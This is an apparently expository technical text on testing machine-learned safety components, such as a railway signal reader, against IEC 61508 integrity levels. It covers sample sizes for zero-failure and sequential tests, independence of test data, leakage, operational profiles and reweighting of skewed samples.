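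The small data sets explain some of this. A test on 1,000 points with no dangerous errors gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the dangerous error rate, so no team could have demonstrated 0.1% on the smallest data set, even by using every point for testing. With 10,000 points, a team could have trained on 7,000, tested on the other 3,000, and met the target if the classifier made no dangerous errors in the test.

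The wrong forecasts are more worrying than the missed target. The rules asked for upper limits, and a sound 95% limit should fall below the true error rate only about one time in 20. More than half of the forecasts failed, which bad luck in the new samples is unlikely to explain. Jens Braband, a jury member, was surprised by the failures because many teams had simply used statistical confidence intervals. He thought teams had perhaps underestimated this part of the task, and noted that they were often careless about assumptions such as independence.

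Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who were outside the contest, also tried the problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), they used one of the data sets to demonstrate a method meant to get more out of limited data than ordinary accuracy testing does. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, each narrower than the smallest distance between a red and a green point, so that each cell should contain only one colour. They then estimated how often a point would fall in each cell, tested the network on random points inside it, and added up the cells' error rates, weighted by those frequencies.

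*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* reports that the method gave an upper limit of 0.49% on the misclassification rate, at 97.5% confidence. Yet the same network had misclassified 1.8% of its test points, compared with 0.05% of its training points. The printed limit appears to use the variance where the paper's formula calls for the standard deviation, but correcting this raises the limit only to about 0.9%, half the observed test error.

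The likely cause is how the method treats empty cells. Even the larger figure of 50,000 points would leave at least a fifth of the cells without data. For those cells, the method takes the network's own majority answer as the correct colour, so it records a cell as perfect even if the network is wrong throughout it. A test on new points with known colours would reveal the mistake.

Braband concluded more broadly from the contest that, without further assumptions, a safety case for a learned classifier needs such a large sample that the approach looks hopeless for high safety requirements. He recommended the analytical approach instead, which starts from a model of the process that generates the data. He noted that few teams had tried this, although the points in one data set looked evenly spread over the square, which a team could have tested statistically. He expected progress to come first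 in applications with low safety requirements.

The contest supports only part of this. It is good evidence that people get such arguments wrong even under ideal conditions, which is a reason to check every theoretical limit on new data, but it is weak evidence that no sound argument exists. The entrants were students with eleven weeks to work, some of the data sets were very small, and the teams' limits were hard to compare because they chose different confidence levels. The contest also took place in 2021, so it is little evidence of what researchers could do with the same task today. Braband based his pessimism on a square-root law that does not apply to an error-free test on a second sample. The number of cases needed for such a test grows only in proportion to the strictness of the target, although it is still enormous for SIL 4.

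### Keeping the second sample independent

The inspection company TÜV Austria audits learned systems under a scheme built around independent test data. In its core steps, which Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, the developer defines the application precisely enough for an outsider to draw cases from it, sets minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and shows by a statistical test on independently drawn cases that the system meets them.

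The scheme is not accredited, and passing it does not replace the formal assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. It also requires a much lower level of proof than a SIL does. In the paper's worked example, a system must be at least 90% accurate. Getting 94 of 100 cases right does not demonstrate this at 95% confidence, but getting 188 of 200 right does. The rules for handling the data still apply to stricter targets, though.

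Schweighofer and colleagues say that developers should have no chance to inspect the test data in any way. The simplest arrangement is for an assessor, or a department that does not report to the developers, to collect and store it. Kaur likewise recommends that independent bodies keep test sets for AI models under controlled access. In its competition, Siemens sent the finalists unlabelled points and asked them to return the labels. This arrangement is weaker because developers see the inputs, and in two dimensions a person could have labelled many of the points by eye. It is safer to run the model where the data is held.

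The custodian should open the sample only after the developers have handed over the frozen model, including its thresholds and all input processing. A cryptographic fingerprint of the files prevents anyone from swapping the model later. By then, both sides should also have agreed in writing on the number of cases, the confidence level, the definition of a dangerous error and the result that counts as a pass.

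The second sample is best used only once. A test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a model that misses the target. If a developer submits 20 such models, each to its own independent test, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the attempts. A developer who wants up to five attempts at a target of 10⁻³ would have to pass at 99% confidence each time, which takes about 4,600 error-free cases instead of 3,000.

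For models that developers retrain repeatedly, Schweighofer and colleagues propose the fallback procedure, which is less wasteful. Each planned version receives a share of the 5% error allowance. If a version passes, its share carries over to the next version, and if it fails, its share is lost. With five equal shares, the second version would have an error allowance of 2% if the first passed and 1% if it failed.

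None of this helps if the developers learn which cases the model got wrong. They will naturally fix the model for those cases, and the sample then becomes tuning data. So between attempts the custodian should report only whether the model passed. But a dangerous error is often too important to leave unexplained. It is then sensible to give the developers the whole sample to learn from and collect a new one for the next test.

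Information can leak from the test cases into the model without anyone looking at those cases. Schweighofer and colleagues recall an early version of a well-known network for detecting pneumonia. Its developers divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets. The network could recognise features of individual patients instead of signs of disease. Its performance fell when the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set.

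TÜV Austria's auditors have found the same fault with video, where frames from one sequence ended up in both the training and the test data. For the signal reader, all images from one approach to a signal have to go into the same sample. Whether the second sample may include signals from the training data depends on the intended use. If the train will run only on the line where the developers recorded the training data, new journeys past the same signals are a fair test. If the operator wants to use the reader elsewhere, the testers need signals that were not in the training data.

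Information about the test cases can also leak into the model if, before the split, developers scale the inputs using averages from the whole collection or select the most informative measurements using the whole collection. Duplicates are another common cause of leaks, and the custodian can search for them by comparing the second sample with the training data.

The first sign of a leak is often a suspiciously good score, or a single input that predicts the answer almost perfectly by itself. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies birds by their calls, where the recordings of different species come from sources that use different audio formats. The model could learn to recognise the format and ignore the bird. Held-out recordings from the same sources would not expose this, because they have the same formats, but new recordings all made with one device would.

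## Calculating the sample size for each integrity level

Once testers can keep a second sample away from the developers, they have to decide how large to make it. The usual design is a zero-failure test, which a system passes only if it makes no dangerous error in a predetermined number of cases.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose the signal reader misreads each red signal with probability p. It then reads one signal correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent signals correctly with probability

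(1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers want this probability to be small when p is at the limit, so that a reader that bad would rarely pass. At a confidence level C they accept a chance of 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. At 95% confidence, −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so the test requires about 3/p cases. At 99%, −ln 0.01 is 4.605, so it requires about 4.6/p. Even for a limit as high as 0.1, the approximation gives 30 cases, close to the 29 given by the exact formula.

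For a function whose failure rate is measured per hour, the engineer counts hours instead of cases. If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same steps give 3/λ failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6/λ at 99%. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the hourly formula from the per-case one. A program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p runs for t hours without failing with probability (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly e^(−Kpt), so λ is K × p.

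Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if p stays the same and the outcome of one case does not depend on the cases before it. Conventional software often fails to meet these conditions. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) discusses a client who has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use them as evidence for SIL 3. An operating system keeps internal state from start-up to shut-down, so its behaviour at any moment depends on everything that has happened since it started, and the hours are not independent trials. A frozen image classifier meets the conditions much better because its output depends only on the image. A signal reader that tracks a signal across several images does have a memory, but testers can reset it before each signal and count the whole approach as one case.

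Rearranged, the formula gives a 95% upper limit of 3/n on the error rate, not an estimate of it. If the system reads all 3,000 red signals in a test correctly, the limit is 0.1%, but the true rate could be 0.05% or one in a million, and we cannot tell which from the test.

A 95% confidence level means that a system at the limit would fail the test 19 times in 20. Ladkin describes it more loosely, as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. But the chance that a system that passed meets its target also depends on how good the candidates were. Suppose developers submit 100 signal readers, of which 90 have an error rate just over the limit and ten have a tenth of the permitted rate. Four or five of the 90 would pass by luck, and about seven of the ten good ones would pass. More than a third of the readers that passed would then miss the target, even if every test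 was run correctly.

### The requirement for each level

A function meets a SIL if its failure rate is below the upper edge of that level's band, so that edge is the natural limit to use in the formula.

| Level | Demands without failure, 95% | Demands without failure, 99% | Hours without failure, 95% | Hours without failure, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
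| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |

Ladkin gives the same figures, and so does *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). The 95% requirement rises from 34 years of operation at SIL 1 to 34,000 years at SIL 4.

The demand columns, which look far easier to satisfy, apply only to functions that act at most about once a year. For such a function, 30,000 demands represent at least 30,000 years of service. Testers can run these demands quickly by skipping the idle time between them.

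Published requirements often differ from this table by a factor of ten. For SIL 1, Schäbe and Braband (2015) ask for 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 3 divided by the upper edge of the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁵ per hour. Braband and Schäbe (2020) ask for 3 million hours, which is 3 divided by the lower edge, 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, at least in its 2010 edition, uses the lower edge of each SIL band. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide to the annex from the chip maker Analog Devices, reconstructs the entry for SIL 2 as 30 million hours at 95% confidence, which is 3 divided by 10⁻⁷. On the same basis, SIL 1 takes 3 million hours and SIL 4 takes 3 billion. The 300,000 hours that Schäbe and Braband attribute to IEC 61508 therefore fit the upper edge of the SIL 1 band but not the annex's table. The 2020 paper mixes the two edges. Its SIL 4 figure of 300 million hours comes from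 the upper edge and its SIL 1 figure from the lower, so SIL 4 appears to take only 100 times as much testing as SIL 1 when the real factor is 1,000.

Analog Devices suggests that the annex may have made this choice because the component under evaluation is only one part of a safety function and so gets a tenth of the function's allowance. That is sensible when nobody has worked out the component's share. Engineers who have already given the component an explicit share should use the upper edge, because otherwise they count the same reserve twice. If the risk analysis produced a specific target, such as 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, they should use that instead of either edge, and the test takes about 5.7 million hours.

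The sample size also depends on the required confidence level. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires only 70% confidence in its proven-in-use argument, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to 1.2. A car maker therefore needs 12 million hours to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, whereas IEC 61508 would require 30 million.

The signal reader is allowed half the hourly limit and meets one red signal an hour. At 95% confidence, it has to read 600,000 red signals without a dangerous error for SIL 1, 6 million for SIL 2, 60 million for SIL 3 and 600 million for SIL 4. Testing it on a busier line would not shorten the test, because the limit per signal would become stricter in proportion to the number of signals an hour, and SIL 1 would still take 600,000 hours of running.

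### Failures during the test

The zero-failure test is the shortest test at a given confidence level, but a single dangerous error ends it. Testers can plan to tolerate a few errors if they make the sample larger. Let m be the number of errors they would expect from a system exactly at the limit, so that m = np. The chance that such a system makes at most k errors is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!).

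Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the multiplier that replaces 3. With k = 0, the bracket is 1 and m is 3.0. With one permitted error, the equation is e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05 and m is 4.7. With two, m is 6.3. Analog Devices describes a spreadsheet shortcut that calculates m as half the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom.

For SIL 1, the signal reader could therefore pass with at most one misread signal in 950,000, or at most two in 1.26 million.

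The testers must choose the number of permitted errors before they start. Suppose they plan a zero-failure test of 3/p cases but extend it to 4.7/p if one error occurs, and to 6.3/p if there are two. A system exactly at the limit would pass each of these tests on its own 5% of the time, but with three chances it passes 9.4% of the time. If the testers could extend the test indefinitely, such a system would eventually pass.

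A failed test still yields a valid result if the testers kept to the planned number of cases. If the reader misreads one of 600,000 red signals, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 4.7/600,000, or about 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. That exceeds the SIL 1 target of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but it may be low enough for a less demanding application.

#### Repairing the model and counting on

Developers who retrain a system to fix an error may want to keep the cases already tested, but those cases don't count toward the new version's sample. Suppose the reader misreads signal number 500,000. The developers retrain it until it gets that signal right, and the new version then reads another 100,000 correctly. The new version's sample is 100,000 signals with no errors, rather than 600,000 with one error since corrected.

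But the new version has read only 100,000 new signals, which gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times the target. If repaired errors did not count, every system would eventually pass. A reader that misreads one red signal in 100 would reach 600,000 correct readings after about 6,000 repairs, even if the repairs had no effect.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix may also introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper bound on how bad that fault could be. To be confident that the software is even as reliable as it was before the failure, someone has to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A fix to a conventional program may be confined to a few lines, but retraining a network can change every parameter, and therefore its output for any input.

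Reliability growth models are statistical models that use the whole history of failures and repairs. They predict the current failure rate from the way the gaps between failures lengthen as developers remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the model predicted an average of 289 units until the next failure. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it predicted 1,054. The running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the predicted time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Later repairs improve reliability less because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Most growth models also assume that every repair succeeds.

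### The chance that a good system passes

A 95% confidence level limits the consumer's risk, which is the risk that a bad system passes. The developer also faces the producer's risk, which is the risk that a good system fails by chance. This risk is large in a zero-failure test. If the system's true error rate is a fraction r of the limit p, it passes a test of 3/p cases with probability e^(−3r). That probability is only 22% at half the limit and 74% at a tenth of the limit. For a 90% chance of passing, the system's error rate would have to be about 1/28 of the limit.

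A larger test that allows some errors is less likely to reject a good system, as the table shows. Every test in the table has a consumer's risk of 5%.

| Errors permitted | Cases needed | Red signals for the reader at SIL 1 | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 600,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 950,000 | 31% | 92% |
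| 2 | 6.3/p | 1.26 million | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 2.1 million | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19.4/p | 3.9 million | 82% | over 99% |
| 22 | 31.4/p | 6.3 million | 95% | over 99% |

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for the number of cases when both risks are fixed in advance. If p₀ is the limit and p the true rate that the developer expects, then

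n ≥ (z₁√[p(1 − p)] + z₂√[p₀(1 − p₀)])² / (p₀ − p)²,

where z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and are both 1.645 when each risk is 5%. For a system at half the limit, the formula gives about 32/p₀, close to the exact figure in the last row. That is more than ten times the size of the zero-failure test.

So the easiest way to pass is usually to build a better model. A system with a failure rate a tenth of the limit has a 97% chance of passing a test of 6.3/p cases, while one at half the limit needs five times as many cases for a similar chance. But developers seldom know which of these they have, because finding out would take nearly as much tuning data as the testers have in the second sample. For example, a team that has tuned its reader on 50,000 red signals without an error has little idea whether it will pass a test on 600,000.

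#### A sequential test

Testers who do not want to guess the true rate can use a sequential test, in which they decide as the results come in. After n cases with f dangerous errors, they calculate

R = 0.1ᶠ × e^(0.9np),

where p is again the limit. R compares two explanations of the results. It is the number of times more probable they are if the system fails at a tenth of the limit than if it fails at the limit itself. Every correct answer raises R a little, and every dangerous error divides it by ten. The system passes as soon as R reaches 20.

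For a system at the limit, R starts at 1 and its average stays at 1, however long the test runs. The chance that R ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20, so the consumer's risk is at most 5% even though the testers check the result after every case. The chance is lower for worse systems. The test is a variant of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

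A system that makes no errors passes after 3.3/p cases, about 11% more than in the zero-failure test, and each error adds 2.6/p. At SIL 1 the signal reader would need about 670,000 red signals, plus 510,000 for every one it misread. A system with an error rate a tenth of the limit will eventually pass, after 4.5/p cases on average. One at half the limit has about an even chance of ever passing, compared with 22% in the zero-failure test. The testers may also stop whenever they run out of money, because abandoning a test cannot let a bad system through.

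Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply the same principle to estimating the failure rate of ordinary programs. They note that common confidence limits, including Hoeffding's, hold only at a sample size fixed in advance, so they use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that stay valid whenever the testers stop.

### Two arguments against testing for very low rates

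Two 1993 papers concluded that testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical software. Engineers still cite both when someone proposes to prove a high SIL statistically.

Butler and Finelli start from a typical aircraft requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. At that rate, testing one copy would take 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

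They also show that reliability growth models do not solve the problem. They took data from an earlier experiment on six programs, fitted a line to the logarithm of each program's failure rate as its developers removed successive bugs, and extended the line to the required rate. One program would need 23 bugs removed to reach that rate, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The extrapolation is crude, since it rests on six points for that program, but a more careful one could hardly shorten the time by the factor of thousands needed.

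Butler and Finelli apply their conclusion to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they call ultrareliability. SIL 3 and SIL 4 require these rates of functions whose failures are measured per hour. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. With one input an hour it needs 32 years, and with one a month it needs 16 days. They set this exception aside because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

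Many learned systems fall under the exception. The signal reader makes only one decision an hour, but testers can replay recorded signals on as many computers as they like. If a computer needs 20 seconds for each signal, 600 million signals take 380 years on one machine but less than five months on 1,000, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle even at SIL 4. The testers would still need 600 million recordings of red signals, all independent of the training data and with known correct answers.

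Littlewood and Strigini ask how much a failure-free record says about the future. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate λ and updates it as evidence comes in. Their observer knows nothing and gives every value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability of a further t hours without failure is then

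∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t), with λ running from zero to infinity.

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a failure-free period gives only even odds of getting through another of the same length. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

Counting red signals instead of hours gives nearly the same result. A reader that has just passed its SIL 1 test with 600,000 correct readings has about an even chance of reading the next 600,000 without a dangerous error. A fleet that meets 500,000 red signals a year takes a little over 14 months to meet 600,000.

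These even odds come from the same evidence as the 95% confidence, although they sound much worse. The same observer would also say that λ is below 3/t₀ with 95% probability. The odds are only even because a system may well fail at least once in another full period, even if its failure rate is well below that limit.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that an observer who gives every failure rate equal weight is unrealistic, so they also consider one with some faith in the software. In one of their examples, this observer wants to give the system a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, after a test of 1,000 failure-free hours. The observer must already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that other evidence can usually justify such a strong starting belief.

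#### What has changed since

Nobody has found a mistake in the arithmetic, and it applies to learned systems as much as to any others. Looking back at the earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that its basic message still holds, but that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the testers' own answers are right. If the testers mislabel one red signal in a million as green, they could overlook the system making the same mistake on those signals, and adding more cases would not help.

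Requirements have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, while the one proposed for a newer British reactor design needed 10⁻⁹. A zero-failure test would take 30 million demands for the older system and 3 billion for the newer one.

Some engineers have concluded from this that design faults should not be given probabilities, because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Others have used the 1993 arguments to defend certifying aircraft software on the quality of its development alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position, arguing that if a calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence in a system, the people deciding whether to use it should know that. This is surely right for learned systems, where evidence about the development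 process is weaker than for conventional software.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for some of the validation work at SIL 4, but Part 7 acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

There is more agreement that testing can work at lower integrity levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Ladkin and Littlewood are more cautious and see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone at SIL 2 and above.

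Littlewood and Strigini say they meant readers of their 1993 paper to calculate how much testing their own target and confidence level require, then decide whether that much is feasible. Other writers often credit the paper with a fixed limit on what testing can show, usually 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed one and that applying the same limit to every system would be absurd. At 95% confidence, showing 10⁻⁴ per demand takes 30,000 cases, which is feasible for many learned systems. The signal reader's SIL 4 target takes 20,000 times as many.

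## Drawing a representative sample and recognising every failure

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that every case counts in full, which is true only under the conditions in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 (IEC, 2000). The test data must follow the same distribution as demands in operation, the test runs must be statistically independent with regard to the cause of a failure, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect any failure that occurs.

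Conventional safety systems often meet the last two conditions fairly easily. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives the example of a nuclear protection system. The system normally resets after every reactor trip, so each test starts afresh, and every simulated incident should end in a trip, so a failure is obvious. All three conditions are harder to meet when testing a neural network that interprets camera images.

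### Matching the mix of situations

Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a system that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. Two experienced testers each choose 1,000 images. One takes 100 dogs and 900 cats and measures 94%, while the other takes 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Both count correctly, but neither sample matches Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats. At that ratio, 1,000 random photographs would show about 429 dogs and 571 cats, and the accuracy in use is 90.7%. The second tester would therefore reject the system even though it meets the promised 90%.

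The same thing can happen to the signal reader. Suppose it misreads one red signal in a million in clear weather and one in 10,000 in fog, and the train meets 2% of its red signals in fog. Its overall error rate is

0.98 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶,

which is below the SIL 1 limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A sample recorded only in clear weather would suggest a third of that rate. On a line where 10% of red signals are in fog, the rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the limit, although nobody had changed the reader.

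In practice, a learned system's performance can differ greatly between situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, sorted an object detector's results on road images by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in the images, and the same share on clear days. On rainy nights it found 58%, and in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people.

When testers draw cases at random from operation, the pooled failure rate is right for that mix of situations, however much the situations differ. Herd and colleagues argue that a single failure rate for all situations is rarely adequate for learned components, which is too strong if they mean it as an objection to the zero-failure test. But a pooled rate doesn't show which situations the failures occur in, and it stops being right when the mix changes.

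A pooled rate can also be unfair. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸ on the tracks. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸, so the system roughly meets its target even though people with dark skin bear nearly all the risk. Wiesbrock would apply the limit to each group separately. Each group then needs a full sample, which doubles the total sample size for two groups.

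### Writing down an operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in use. In its simplest form, it is a list of situations with a probability for each. Nuclear engineers list the incidents a protection system must respond to and test each one in proportion to its expected frequency. Bishop and Povyakalo report that testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based part of the protection at Sizewell B to support a claim that its probability of failure was 10⁻³ per demand.

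Testers who pick cases at random from real journeys do not need a written profile, because the journeys already contain each situation in the right proportion, including situations nobody thought to list. Simulation tests require a written profile, which also helps testers check whether a collection of cases is balanced and correct it if it is not.

A complete list soon becomes unmanageable. Ten properties with four possible values each, such as wind, visibility and type of line, already have more than a million combinations. Wiesbrock gets around this with what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a formal description of the things that can occur in some domain, with their properties and relations, and the extension adds how often they occur. For automatic train operation, the method goes roughly as follows:

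1. List the things that matter, such as track, signals, road crossings and weather, and divide each property into classes. Wind, for instance, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong. One choice of class for every property is an abstract test case.
2. Give each property a distribution of its own, ignoring all the others. Meteorological institutes can supply the frequency of fog and heavy rain, and railway institutes the shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines.
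3. Describe the dependencies as simple rules. It does not snow in warm weather, temperature peaks around midday, and faster lines have longer and gentler curves.
4. Let an algorithm find a joint distribution that keeps all the frequencies from step 2 and follows the rules as closely as those frequencies allow. A noise setting loosens rules that hold only roughly.
5. Draw abstract test cases at random from the joint distribution, and then a specific value from each class. A "fast" train, defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become one at 87 km/h.
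6. Turn each case into realistic images in a simulator and run the model on them.

Step 4 removes the need for a huge table. If it snows 5% of the time and the temperature is low 30% of the time, the algorithm puts all the snow into the cold periods. It then snows for a sixth of the cold time and never when it is warm, and nobody has to enter those figures.

Wiesbrock would keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. He reports that in experiments even rough profiles did much better than combinatorial testing, which gives each combination about the same number of cases. The AI-LOK research project has tried a rudimentary version on railway object detection.

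A written profile suits moderate targets better than strict ones. Wiesbrock's railway example uses uniform distributions in many places for simplicity, and it omits effects such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. These simplifications hardly matter for a target of 90% accuracy. But if the signal reader always fails in a situation that occurs at one red signal in 100,000, that situation adds 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, which is twice the whole SIL 1 limit, and no meteorological table would reveal it. For targets this strict, a written profile is more useful for checking a random sample of real journeys than for replacing it.

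Annex D also describes a test whose inputs cover the whole input space evenly. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a post to a system safety mailing list, saw the logic of testing in proportion to likely use but asked whether the even version was there to keep costs down. Its purpose seems instead to be finding misplaced thresholds. In IEC's example, a shutdown function depends on two variables, and 10,000 evenly spread cases check its thresholds to within 1% of each variable's range. The test is sensible for that purpose, but it does not measure how often the function will fail in service.

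### Reweighting a skewed sample

Testers often already have a collection with the wrong mix. They can assign each case to a class in the profile and weight the results by how common the class is in operation. The tester with too many cats would calculate

3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%,

which is the correct figure. Wiesbrock notes that labelling old cases more precisely takes less work than collecting new ones, but warns that the statistical significance has to be recalculated.

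The price of reweighting is precision. The tester has only 100 dogs, and they now determine 43% of the result. If pᵢ is the frequency of class i in operation, qᵢ its error rate and nᵢ the number of cases tested, the standard error of the reweighted result is

√[Σ pᵢ² qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / nᵢ].

This comes to 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 images chosen at random. The skewed collection gives only as precise an estimate as about 335 random images would.

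The loss is greater in a zero-failure test. Bishop and Povyakalo work out the limit when the sample has one mix and operation another. The chance of seeing no failures at all is about e^(−Σnᵢqᵢ). At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out every set of error rates for which this chance is below 5%, which means every set with Σnᵢqᵢ above 3. The worst set that remains has all its failures in the class that the sample underrepresents most. The failure rate in operation is therefore at most

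3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

If the sample has the right mix, pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/n for every class and the limit is the familiar 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 images. If the system had made no errors on the 1,000-image collection with 100 dogs, the limit would be 3 × (3/7)/100, or 1.3%, about the same as for 233 images with the right mix.

The limit can rise sharply if a class with few tests turns out to be more common than expected. In a numerical example, Bishop and Povyakalo take 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, which give a limit of 10⁻³ if the profile is right. One class has only six tests because the engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it really makes up 10.2%, the limit rises about 40-fold, to 4%. An older formula for the same problem gives 0.2%, which is far too optimistic. With 300 extra tests in that class, a misjudgement of this size in any class would raise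 the limit by a factor of 2.3 at most, and with 300 extra tests in all five, it would not raise the limit at all.

Weighting cannot make up for a class with no cases in the sample. The system might fail every time in that class, so the testers have to add the class's whole frequency to the limit. If the sample includes no cases in snow and the train meets 1% of its red signals in snow, the limit cannot fall below 1%.

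The weighting is also only as accurate as the sorting of results into classes. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some of their clear-day results into other classes, even a few misplaced results visibly raised the estimated detection rate for fog at dawn, because that class had so little data of its own.

### Identical or similar conditions

How closely the sample must match operation is disputed. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to the one in the record: "Not merely similar; but identical." In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a debug mode, which opens its internal data to maintenance staff but stops it from performing its critical function. The maintainers know the combination, but the engineer who wants to reuse the software may not. The operating record leaves out debug sessions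 because they seemed irrelevant. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail each time, even though the two distributions differ only at that point.

Their other example concerns influences that are missing from the record. A developer assured assessors that some moderately critical software did not depend on GPS, a dependence its designers had explicitly tried to avoid. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of hours logged with good GPS reception would have revealed the dependence.

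Schäbe and Braband set weaker conditions for a proven-in-use argument, requiring only similar, typical environments. They consider it enough if the statistical assumptions hold approximately and are plausible. They want standards to set minimum requirements and assessors to make sure that developers meet them. Annex D requires an equal distribution for tests, but only a similar profile for combining operating records from several sites.

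A random sample supports conclusions about inputs that were not in it, just as an opinion poll supports conclusions about voters who were not asked. Ladkin and Littlewood's stricter demand for operating systems, that exactly the inputs in the record occur again, is therefore more than the mathematics requires. Taken literally, that demand could not be met by any learned system that uses a camera, because a camera practically never records the same image twice. In his later paper, Ladkin asks for "statistically identical" conditions, which is closer to what the formula needs.

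Nobody can prove that a sample is statistically identical to the conditions in operation, because weather, timetables and trackside scenery change. But an engineer can work out how much the two could differ before a claim no longer held.

If future operation includes a kind of input that was missing from the sample, the failure rate can rise by as much as that input's frequency. Ladkin and Littlewood are right about this case. A debug combination that occurs once in 10,000 demands can add 10⁻⁴ to the failure rate, which would invalidate a claim of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but hardly affect one of 10⁻¹.

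If only the proportions of situations change, and none becomes more than twice as common as it was in the sample, the failure rate can at most double. The engineer can allow for this by halving the target failure rate, which doubles the size of the test.

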